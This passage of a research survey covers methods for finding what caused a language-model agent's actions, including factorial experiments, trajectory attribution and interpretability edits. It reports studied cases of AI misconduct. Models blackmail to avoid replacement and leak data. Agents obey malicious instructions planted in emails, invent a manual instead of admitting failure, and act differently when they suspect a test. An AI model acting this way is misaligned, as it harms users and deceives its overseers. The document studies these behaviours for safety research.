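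The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling the model not to do anything people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. When a goal or a conflict had a clear effect on one model in one environment, it increased the unwanted behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the behaviour would achieve its apparent purpose had little effect. The researchers saw this as some evidence that consequences weren't strongly driving the models, but acknowledged that the models may not have detected the subtle cues about them.

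They also compared six factors that should matter to a strategic agent, such as threats and conflicting goals, with six others. They used a Shapley value to divide the regression's explanatory power between the two groups and found roughly equal shares. For most models, the strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of that power.

### Features that work in combination

Average effects miss features that matter only in combination, like the cues of the exclusive-or agent. To detect them, the analyst can measure how much one feature's effect changes with the value of the other. If p(x, y) is the probability of the action for two on-off features, their interaction is

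[p(1, 1) − p(0, 1)] − [p(1, 0) − p(0, 0)]

For the exclusive-or agent this is (0 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −2.

Baig and colleagues found that a high guest rating helped a hotel more when it was based on more reviews. But interactions are harder to measure than average effects. According to simulations they ran beforehand, with 3,024 choices they could reliably detect an average effect of the rating of about 2.3 points, but an interaction between the rating and the number of reviews only if it was at least about 5.4 points. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as small as the average effect would take five to six times as many choices.

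Järviniemi and colleagues' regression adds up the factors' contributions and has no interaction terms. For a few combinations of model and environment, they estimated how much of the variation in behaviour any function of the experimental settings could explain. Even a regression with extra factors explained only about half of that explainable variation on average, and interactions may account for some of the rest.

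A careful design can reduce the number of runs. *MemTrial* (2026) tests how past experiences retrieved from memory affect a language model that manages an investment portfolio. Four experiences, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, but the method uses only the eight with an even number of experiences: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each experience appears in half of these eight, and each pair appears together in two. The analyst can then measure the effect of one experience without confusing it with an interaction between two others.

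Running only some of the 16 combinations makes it impossible to separate the effect of one experience from the joint interaction of the other three. On the benchmarks where the researchers ran all 16, this confounding added between 13% and 17% to the variance of the noise. An analyst who expects such an interaction to be large would need to run all 16 combinations.

### Changes of wording

Random assignment shows that a sentence changed an agent's behaviour, but the sentence may have altered several features. Verma and Srivastava call an intervention hard if it sets the chosen variables without affecting others, and soft if it also changes other variables, as most changes of wording do.

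Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to vary whether a forbidden action would work. One of their prompts says that someone will review emails to outside addresses before they go out, which may delay them for hours. This makes leaking information by email less effective, but it also suggests human oversight, which was a separate factor in the experiment. If such a prompt changed the agent's behaviour, the analyst couldn't tell which of the two features was responsible.

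An addition that has little effect can serve as a control. Baig and colleagues indicated that a hotel had an eco-certificate by adding a line to its description, which also made the description longer. The line about management responses lengthened the description too but had almost no effect, so length alone probably doesn't explain the certificate's effect.

Another check is to repeat the experiment with different wordings of the same request. Baig and colleagues used nine wordings, and the effects of the attributes varied little between them, with standard deviations of at most 1.5 points. They also gave the hotels neutral invented names, which they expected to have no influence. A joint test of the 40 names found a small but statistically significant effect. Because they had assigned the names at random, the effect didn't bias the estimates for the other attributes.

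When an analyst rewrites a longer passage, the experiment measures the effect of the whole revision. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents, and kept the products in the same positions before and after. The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. To find out which words mattered, an analyst would have to change them separately.

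### Agents that recognise a test

Random assignment makes comparisons fair within an experiment, but an agent may behave differently outside it. Suppose an agent never deletes files when it suspects a test, but otherwise a deadline raises the probability that it deletes a file from 20% to 40%. If it suspects a test in 90% of the experimental runs, the measured effect of the deadline is 2 percentage points instead of 20.

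The way researchers develop a test can also distort its results. In their first versions, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unwanted behaviour, so they modified the environments until it appeared. If researchers do this using only prompts that threaten the model with replacement, they may end up with a prompt that produces the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the threat. When they remove the threat, the behaviour will probably become less common simply because they never tuned the version without it.

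To reduce this problem, which they call circular analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes comparisons between the factors fairer, but they still selected the environments for producing unwanted behaviour, so they don't know how well the results apply to ordinary use.

They also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, the Claude 4.5 models showed these signs most often. A conflict between the model's goal and people's plans made the signs more common, though it no more than doubled the odds. Such a conflict could therefore affect behaviour both by giving the model a reason to act and by making it suspicious.

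*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may depend on the model and the behaviour.

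A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that what models represent internally about being tested can differ from what they write. Detecting this usually requires access to the model's internals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier work that used a behavioural sign instead. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional notes about data types) to its code only during tests. Another study then looked for cases in which the model added them without mentioning a test, since it was probably treating those situations as tests. This method depends on the special training, because an ordinary agent gives no such signal.

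Experimenters can also compare tests with real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted awareness, when a model itself suggests that it may be in a test, from prompted awareness, its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The researchers took tasks from their institute's everyday use of a coding agent and ran summaries of them through the test software. Comparing these runs with the original ones shows whether the software reveals that the model is being tested, and comparing them with runs on invented test tasks shows whether the tasks do. The software can be made more realistic, but the tasks may be harder to disguise because many of the risks under study arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to these models. A well-informed model therefore has good reason to suspect a test when it receives such a task.

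## Recorded trajectories: which earlier step led a language-model agent to act

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why finding errors isn't enough to explain what an agent does. A customer asks a shop's AI agent about a delayed parcel, and the agent gives her a refund she hadn't requested. No step fails, and the agent issues the refund because its memory records that earlier refunds earned high ratings.

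An investigator wants to know which earlier part of this trajectory led to the refund. The candidates include the shop's instructions, the customer's messages, tool results, retrieved memories and the agent's own written reasoning. An experiment with thousands of simulated customers would show what affects refunds in general, but not what led to this one.

If a language-model agent's only memory is the text of its session, a complete record contains the exact input that preceded the action. The analyst can cut or edit this text, give it back to the same model and measure how the probability of the recorded action changes. Each edit is an intervention on the input. The model itself provides the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't need a separate predictor, just as researchers didn't need one when they masked the screens of Atari agents.

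### Scoring a history piece by piece

Qian and colleagues divide a trajectory into pieces C₁, C₂, … in order, each containing one observation or one action. They show the model only the first i pieces and calculate the logarithm of the probability that it would produce the recorded action a next:

ψᵢ = log P(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

The model doesn't have to generate anything, because the analyst supplies the text of the action and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score of a piece is the rise it brings when it first appears:

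gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The following example uses invented numbers. It starts from the shop's instructions and reveals four more pieces.

| Latest piece revealed | Log-probability of the refund | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's instructions | −9.0 | 0.01% | – |
| The customer's question | −8.0 | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| A memory of well-rated refunds | −5.0 | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| A tracking result: the parcel is late | −4.5 | 1.1% | 0.5 |
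| The agent's reasoning: a refund will please her | −0.5 | 61% | 4.0 |

The scores add up to 8.5, the total rise in log-probability from −9.0 to −0.5. They always add up to the total rise because each intermediate log-probability is added once and subtracted once.

Each step's share of the total depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the agent had checked the tracking before it retrieved the memory, and the log-probability had risen from −8.0 to −7.0 and then to −4.5. The tracking result would score 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the memory 2.5 instead of 3.0. Averaging each step's score over all orders would give Shapley values, but many of those orders would put a tool's result before the call that requested it.

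If a fact appears twice, only the first mention gets credit. If the tracking result had also stated that refunds get high ratings, that sentence would get almost no credit, even if the agent would have relied on it without the memory. When two pieces of information matter only together, the later one gets all the credit. For example, a rule that allows refunds after ten days may not make a refund more likely until a tool reports that the parcel is eleven days late.

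The agent's reasoning has the highest score in the table, but the agent might never have written it without the memory. In that case, the reasoning is a mediator, and the memory led to the refund mainly through it. The memory's score of 3.0 measures only how much the memory increases the likelihood that the agent issues the refund without further reasoning, so it omits this path. To measure the memory's whole effect, the analyst would have to delete it and let the agent write new reasoning.

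Pieces also get some credit for supplying the action's wording. A refund call contains an order number, so a tool result with that number makes the exact call much more probable, even if the result did not affect the decision to give a refund. Qian and colleagues suggest replacing the log-probability with a measure of similarity in meaning, but leave this for later work.

### Removing a sentence and keeping it alone

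After finding the high-scoring pieces, Qian and colleagues look for the sentences responsible. They use the history H up to and including the chosen piece, and calculate two quantities for each sentence s in that piece:

Drop(s) = log P(a | H) − log P(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log P(a | s alone) − log P(a | H)

Drop is large if the action becomes much less likely without the sentence. Hold is large if the sentence is enough to make the action likely by itself. The final score is their sum, in which log P(a | H) cancels:

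Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log P(a | s alone) − log P(a | H without s)

The combined score therefore compares the sentence with everything else. This helps when two sentences state the same decisive fact. Drop scores both like irrelevant sentences, but Hold ranks them higher because the action is more likely after the decisive fact than after an irrelevant sentence. However, Hold gives the agent a single sentence without instructions or a request, which the agent never normally receives.

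Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories that they generated with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and smolagents, a software library for building agents. They designed seven of the tasks and took the eighth, which led to the "Belarus" answer, from a public benchmark. The same Llama model calculated the scores.

| What the agent did | Highest-scoring piece |
|---|---|
| A financial adviser instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself |
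| A delivery agent sent a parcel to the garage during a storm | The agent's own update of its memory |
| A fitness coach chose gentle exercises for a user with an injured knee | The agent's own earlier reply about the injury |
| An assistant sent private data to a stranger | An email containing a malicious instruction |
| An assistant answered questions about a memo | The user's questions, with the memo also scoring highly |
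| An assistant wrongly answered "Belarus" | The first set of search results |
| An assistant couldn't find a report and invented a manual based on it | The user's request, which described the report |
| An assistant added up the costs in a file | The contents of the file |

In the storm and knee cases, the highest-scoring piece was the agent's restatement of something the user had told it. The agent probably wouldn't have updated its memory if the user hadn't reported the storm, but the score for the user's report doesn't reflect that. Wording can also affect the scores. In the case of the invented manual, the user's request contained the report's title and main findings, so it would make the manual's text more probable even if something else led the agent to invent a manual instead of admitting failure.

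For a quantitative comparison, five people independently marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the sentences that all five marked served as the reference answer. Drop and Hold ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of tests. Leave-one-out, which uses only the effect of removing each sentence, did so in 81.25%, as did an earlier method called ContextCite. These percentages equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may be two tests out of sixteen. The comparison also used pieces that the piece-by-piece method had already chosen, so it doesn't test that choice.

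### Many random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once instead of one at a time. Each sentence has an even chance of being deleted, independently of the others. The analyst calculates the probability p of the original response after each random deletion and fits a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if not, and the weight wⱼ is the sentence's attribution score. The weights are fitted with LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero. This suits the problem because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

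These weights don't depend on which sentence came first, unlike a score based on revealing the text in order. But a linear model fits poorly when several sentences contain the same information, because the response changes only if all of them are deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving a few deletions out of the fit and checking whether the weights predict their effects.

ContextCite can also miss influence that passes through an earlier part of the response. Suppose a model reads that a man was born in 1990 and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When the analyst scores the second sentence, the first remains in place, so deleting the source hardly changes the score. The agent's reasoning hides the influence of earlier evidence in the same way. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, then "he", deleting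 the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. On two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity in meaning. When they planted a malicious instruction in the text and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

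### Regenerating what follows

In resampling, the analyst cuts the record just before a sentence and lets the model continue from there many times, so the later text is not held fixed. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a language model's written reasoning on mathematics problems. For each sentence S, it compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept S with those from 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. It used only the replacements that clearly differed in meaning from S. The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.

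They also tried forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence, which is close to what piece-by-piece scoring does with actions. Sentences containing calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while those containing plans or changes of course had the largest effect when the model was free to continue. A plan may not immediately make the right answer more likely, but it determines which calculations follow. Piece-by-piece scoring of an agent is therefore likely to underrate early decisions whose effects take several steps to appear.

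These results come from 20 solutions to ten problems, all by one model with 14 billion parameters. The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time, which matters because resampling detects influence only if the outcome can vary.

A model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They then measured a sentence's importance using only continuations that contained none of its content.

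Macar and colleagues applied this method to four reasoning models in a scenario where the model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. Some included statements that the model's survival came before other ethical concerns. These statements disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues concluded that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations, and that the result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the behaviour.

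The experiment supports the conclusion about rationalisation more strongly than the one about self-preservation. It removed sentences from the reasoning but left the scenario unchanged. A model could respond to the threat of replacement without writing about survival. An analyst would have to remove the threat from the prompt to test this.

The result also depends on how an analyst edits the reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had effects near zero on the rate of blackmail, while sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Many of the foreign sentences read as out of place, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. The dispute over removal rules involves the same problem, since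 an edit that the model would never write may reveal little about the text it does write.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They ran a model 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and selected 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the beginning of this reasoning, and let the model finish.

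Inserting more of the reasoning made the model give the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. A method that reports only the top-ranked sentence would describe this influence badly.

### Access and number of runs

| Method | What the model must provide | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Piece by piece | The probability of a given action after a shortened history | One per piece |
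| Drop and Hold | The same, after removing or isolating a sentence | Two per sentence |
| ContextCite | The same, after random deletions | 32 in the original tests |
| Resampling | New continuations from any point in the text | 100 or more per sentence |

The methods in the first three rows only score existing text, while resampling has to generate new text. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so resampling 100 times from every sentence would require more than 14,000 continuations for an average solution. For an agent with tools, the analyst would also need a simulator, because a new continuation may include tool calls whose results aren't in the record.

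Resampling doesn't require probabilities, but the analyst must be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning. Without probabilities, the scoring methods are impractical for rare actions. In the invented example, the refund would appear only about once in 8,000 attempts after the instructions alone.

Macar and colleagues used less computation to study how a model judges job applicants. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. They found, for example, that remarks that a candidate's earlier job was too senior made an interview less likely. This method works for finding common patterns, but one continuation per sentence gives little information about any individual decision.

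### A benchmark for attribution

With only eight trajectories, Qian and colleagues could not tell when their method works and when it fails. In August 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues released 1,351 trajectories in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They come from AgentDojo, which tests agents with malicious instructions hidden in outside data, and from two parts of Agent3Sigma, which add longer conversations and working computer environments. In 409 trajectories the action to explain served the user's task, in 532 it was unsafe, and in 410 the agent refused.

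Each trajectory has one reference answer, the piece labelled as the root cause. Some unsafe actions also have a chain of contributing pieces. Language models helped write these labels. A program checked their format, for example that the cause came before the action, and a language model checked whether they fitted the definitions. Labels that failed went back to a language model for repair. Chen and colleagues list human review among the paper's contributions, but they mention only the automated checks when describing the validation procedure. They acknowledge that some trajectories may have other plausible explanations.

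The table compares piece-by-piece scoring with leave-one-out, which removes one piece from the full history. It shows how often each method ranked the reference answer first.

| Action to explain | Trajectories scored | Piece by piece | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

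Leave-one-out did better overall but worse on ordinary tasks. In 117 of those tasks, the action came directly after the reference answer, and both methods were always right because almost nothing else was in the history. In the other 292, piece-by-piece scoring was right 47% of the time and leave-one-out 12%. Much of the gap is probably because an agent's messages and tool calls restate the user's request as it works, so removing the original request makes little difference. Piece-by-piece scoring still credits the request because it came first.

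The results for chains also fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues distinguish the pieces that spread an attacker's influence from the later ones through which the agent carries out the unsafe action. Leave-one-out found the later pieces better in all three data sources. Piece-by-piece scoring found the pieces that spread the influence better in two of the three, though one of those two had only 12 examples.

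Refusals are harder to explain. Even when the reference answer came immediately before the refusal, piece-by-piece scoring ranked it first in only 18% of cases. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) was 0.554, so it usually came second. Some other piece was therefore making the refusal, or at least its wording, more likely.

### Different questions about the same action

An action can involve several decisions with different origins. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation because a policy allows it, using a reservation number from the customer's first message. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (September 2026), Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues argue that a single ranking for the whole action mixes these origins together. They propose also giving the attribution method a question, such as which policy governed the cancellation or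 where the reservation number came from.

Their benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions about trajectories produced by GPT-4.1 and the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. Each concerns the policy behind an action, where a value in the action came from, the effects of an earlier failure, or the source of unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 proposed the answers and people reviewed them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 cases that both checked. Across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 246 answers (17.6%). All of these had plausible alternatives, and the reviewers then agreed on one answer for each.

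Liu and colleagues assume that the analyst can't query the agent, so they score its record with a small open-weight substitute. Their method

1. writes an alternative to the recorded action that leaves out the part in question, such as proceeding without a particular value,
2. asks the substitute to choose between the two actions, and uses gradients to find which words in the history affect its preference,
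3. gives more weight to words related to the question, and
4. combines the word scores into a score for each step of the history.

This takes two forward passes through the substitute and one backward pass to calculate gradients. The table shows how often the method ranked the reference source first with each of three substitutes, on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1 trajectories. The last two columns give the computing resources used with Granite.

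| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B | Average passes | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 42% | 38% | 37% | 64 | 16.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 45% | 32% | 34% | 41 | 12.9 |
| Piece by piece | 26% | 0.1% | 7% | 41 | 7.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 38% | 57% | 54% | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.8 |

The new method was the fastest, and the most accurate with two of the three substitutes. The older methods were at a disadvantage because they scored the action as a whole and were not given the question. A separate test confirms that the question matters. Liu and colleagues kept the same trajectories and actions but replaced the original question with one about a different aspect, and the average of 1 divided by the original source's rank fell from 0.671 to 0.355.

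The complete system uses all three substitutes. If they agree on the source, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a language model with four billion parameters chooses among their leading candidates. The system found the reference source 64.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 61.2–67.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models given the whole trajectory to read, found it 60.4% of the time (57.3–63.6%), so the intervals overlap. The system took 7.4 seconds per question and Claude took 14.1, but they ran on different hardware. On the questions whose answers no reviewer had flagged, the system scored 70.4% and Claude scored 67.9%.

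The overall scores do not show how much results differed by type of question. The system was much better than Claude at identifying policies (86% against 54%) but much worse at finding where a value came from (37% against 68%). In 73% of its errors about a value's origin, it chose a later step that reused the value. In one case, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order and used it to correct one address, then another. The system chose the first correction instead of the old order.

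### What a substitute model can show

A substitute model's scores show which parts of a record make the action more likely for that model, but the agent may have relied on different parts. A forecaster fitted to a log has the same limitation.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a good substitute model has to behave like the agent. For trajectories recorded from Qwen3.5-9B, they compared the acting model itself with other models. Two Granite models were much less likely than Qwen3.5-9B to produce the recorded actions, but their rankings matched the reference sources better. Liu and colleagues conclude that a substitute can be useful without reproducing the agent's behaviour.

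This result helps an auditor who wants to find relevant passages quickly. It also suggests that success on this benchmark doesn't require information specific to the agent. If the reference answers recorded what had influenced Qwen3.5-9B, we would expect an accurate method to work best on that model. But the result isn't conclusive, because the method may be noisier on some models than on others. Liu and colleagues say that the reference answers describe the visible basis for an action and don't identify causes within the acting model.

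### Causal influence or human plausibility

In all three studies of agents, people or language models chose the reference answers by reading the trajectories, not by removing part of a trajectory and checking whether the agent then acted differently.

Reading the record works well when it contains only one credible explanation. If an email tells an assistant to send private data to an unfamiliar address and the assistant does so, it is hard to see what else could have supplied the idea and the address. On questions about unsafe behaviour, Liu and colleagues' system agreed with the reference source 95% of the time, and Claude did so 99% of the time.

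Reading the record to find which earlier step led an agent to act works less well when the agent might have acted the same way without that step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that lead a model to make a statement from sources that merely support it. For example, a document may contain the right answer to a question that the model could already answer from its training. Someone reading the record would naturally choose the document as the cause, although removing it would not change the answer.

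Some reference answers also depend on a rule about what counts as a cause. Liu and colleagues define the source as the step where the relevant basis for an action first takes effect. In the postcode example this is the old order, which is the right answer for an auditor asking where the postcode came from. But the agent could have copied the postcode from the more recent correction. Deleting the old order from the finished record would then have no effect, and a method that detected this would be marked wrong. Piece-by-piece scoring and leave-one-out can also disagree even when both measure real effects, because they remove different amounts of text.

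ContextCite evaluates attributions by removing text, which doesn't rely on a reader's judgement but favours methods that resemble the test. If the test removes only the top-ranked sentence, leave-one-out is the best possible method by definition. Such a test also holds the later text fixed, so it misses influence that passes through the agent's reasoning.

Repeated runs would give a stronger reference answer, as they did for the professor's hint. The selected reasoning contained no mention of the hint, but Macar and colleagues knew it had influenced the model because they had compared 100 runs with it and 100 without it. Doing the same for every piece of a 20-piece trajectory, and letting the agent continue differently after each removal, would take about 2,100 runs.

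## What behaviour alone leaves undecided about causal roles

An analyst can know that a feature affects an agent's action without knowing whether it does so through a particular belief or goal, or which internal part carries the effect. Suppose repeated runs show that an email made an agent send private data to a stranger. Two further claims that people often make would each need their own evidence: that the agent believed the sender was its manager, and that a particular part of the network carried the email's influence.

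Two driving programs receive the gap g to the car in front and the speed v at which the gap is closing. Program A calculates the time until collision, g/v, and brakes if it is less than two seconds. Program B calculates how much the gap will shrink in two seconds, 2v, and brakes if this is more than g. For any v above zero, g/v < 2 exactly when 2v > g, so the two programs behave identically. Program C works like A, but it stores the time in two places and brakes if either copy is below two seconds.

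| Test, starting from a gap of 50 metres closing at 30 metres per second | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| Increase the gap to 70 metres | doesn't brake | doesn't brake | doesn't brake |
| Overwrite one stored time with ten seconds | doesn't brake | has no stored time | brakes |

Changing the gap shows that it affects all three programs. A and C brake because they have calculated a short time until collision, and B does not, but no series of inputs, however long, can show this difference. Editing the stored time can show that A brakes for this reason. C has more than one copy of the time, so an analyst who edited only one would wrongly conclude that the time doesn't matter. This is the same problem as with the lamp and the buzzer, but inside the agent.

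With further assumptions, behavioural tests can sometimes settle a feature's causal role. An analyst who knew that the program was either A or B could tell them apart by testing it when the gap isn't closing, because A then divides by zero and may crash. Behavioural tests can also identify a mediator that lies outside the agent. Pushing a maze agent to the opposite wall revealed how it remembered a cue, but only because it used its position as its memory.

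### Editing the maze network

The regressions on the cheese-seeking mouse related its choices to distances in the maze. The same researchers also edited the network's internals. About halfway through, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. By moving the cheese and watching these numbers, the researchers found eleven channels that tracked its location.

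If these channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their values with values from another maze should change the mouse's move only if the cheese is somewhere else in that maze. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports a test of this in 200 mazes. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the cheese's location, but also some other information.

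An earlier test gave weaker support. The average change in action probabilities over 30 mazes was 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with it in the same place. For eleven other channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had expected a clearer difference. However, averaging over a whole maze can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has to choose.

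The researchers could also often draw the mouse towards a chosen place in the maze by setting the single corresponding number in channel 55 to a high value. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to the target. On small mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

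These edits gave evidence the regressions couldn't about how the cheese's location influences the mouse. In the examples shown, the mouse went for the cheese when the researchers copied the channels from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, and ignored it when they copied them from a maze with cheese far from the corner. The regressions had found the same pattern, but here the researchers produced it by changing only internal values.

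The edits did not settle whether the channels represent a belief or a goal. A reader asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's cheese-seeking motivation, when it might just encode where the mouse thinks the cheese is. Moving the channel's high value would redirect the mouse in either case. The researchers replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation, and that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The first part of this reply is about terminology. An agent that sought cheese in some situations and avoided it in others would allow a better test, because changing its belief about the cheese's location should redirect both behaviours.

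In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's internal values differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference as the mouse moved through the maze. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In some mazes it behaved exactly as if there were no cheese, but in others it didn't, so removing the perception of cheese doesn't fully explain the effect. Adding the difference instead of subtracting it had no effect on cheese-seeking. The researchers acknowledged that they did not yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels.

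### Stated beliefs as predictors

Language models often write down what they take their situation to be, but these statements may not be the beliefs behind their actions. For example, in the best-known experiment from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, a model learns that it is about to be replaced and has information it could use for blackmail. According to Fortune (2025), the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

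The Jerusalem Post reports that the models in the study behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real than when they concluded it was a test. A model's conclusion therefore helps predict its action. But the models reached these conclusions themselves, so, as in any comparison drawn from a log, some other factor could have influenced both the conclusion and the action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent begins half of its runs with cautious reasoning and half with bold reasoning. In cautious runs, it concludes that the situation is a test 80% of the time and resorts to blackmail 10% of the time. In bold runs, it concludes that the situation is a test 20% of the time and resorts to blackmail 70% of the time. Within each group, the conclusion makes no difference to the action. Blackmail would still occur in 58% of the runs where the agent concludes that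 the situation is real and only 22% of those where it concludes that the situation is a test, because the opening reasoning is a confounder.

The influence could also run in the other direction. A model already inclined to refuse may justify refusing by writing that the situation is a test. Even if that statement has no effect on the action, the belief might, since what models write about being tested can differ from what they represent internally, as Heidari and colleagues found.

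To test whether a model's belief that its situation is real causes it to blackmail, an analyst has to change that belief, for example by adding evidence that the situation is real to randomly chosen runs. Suppose a realistic detail raises the share of runs in which the model concludes that the situation is real from 40% to 60%, and the share in which it blackmails from 30% to 36%. If the detail affects blackmail only through this conclusion, and never makes the model more suspicious, then the conclusion raises the probability of blackmail by 30 percentage points (6 divided by 20) in the runs where the detail changed it. The first condition is hard to meet. A longer email history, for instance, might make the situation more realistic but also make the victim more sympathetic.

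Another way is to cut off the model's reasoning just before its conclusion and let it continue from either "this is real" or "this is a test". This measures the effect of the written statement, and works best with versions the model produced, since models tend to ignore sentences that others insert. An analyst with access to the internals could instead alter the model's representation of being tested without changing the text. If all three interventions changed the behaviour in the same direction, that would be strong evidence that the belief affects it. Later experiments by Schoen, Knecht and their colleagues on other behaviours gave mixed results.

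In an Alignment Science Blog post on simulated audits, Anthropic also distinguishes what a model did from why it did it. A model that helps with a harmful request may not have recognised the harm, or may have recognised it and helped anyway, and its reply can be the same in both cases.

### Goals as predictions of behaviour

One response is to define goals by behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals and beliefs to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. On this view, programs A and B have the same goal because they behave identically, and an analyst doesn't need to look inside them.

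MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The analyst proposes a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, and predicts the agent's actions on the assumption that it pursues U with some degree of competence. For a single decision between k actions, the predicted probability of action a after observation o is

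π_β(a | o) = exp(β E[U | a, o]) / Σ exp(β E[U | b, o])

where the sum runs over the actions b, and β represents competence. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The score is the average advantage of this prediction over random guessing, at the value of β that predicts best:

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a | o) − log(1/k)]

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is log 2. The score is 0.19 with natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and so would one that always avoided it. For sequences of decisions, the calculation also accounts for later rewards.

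If the utility function is unknown, the analyst can search a class of functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best utility function stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were its only goal.

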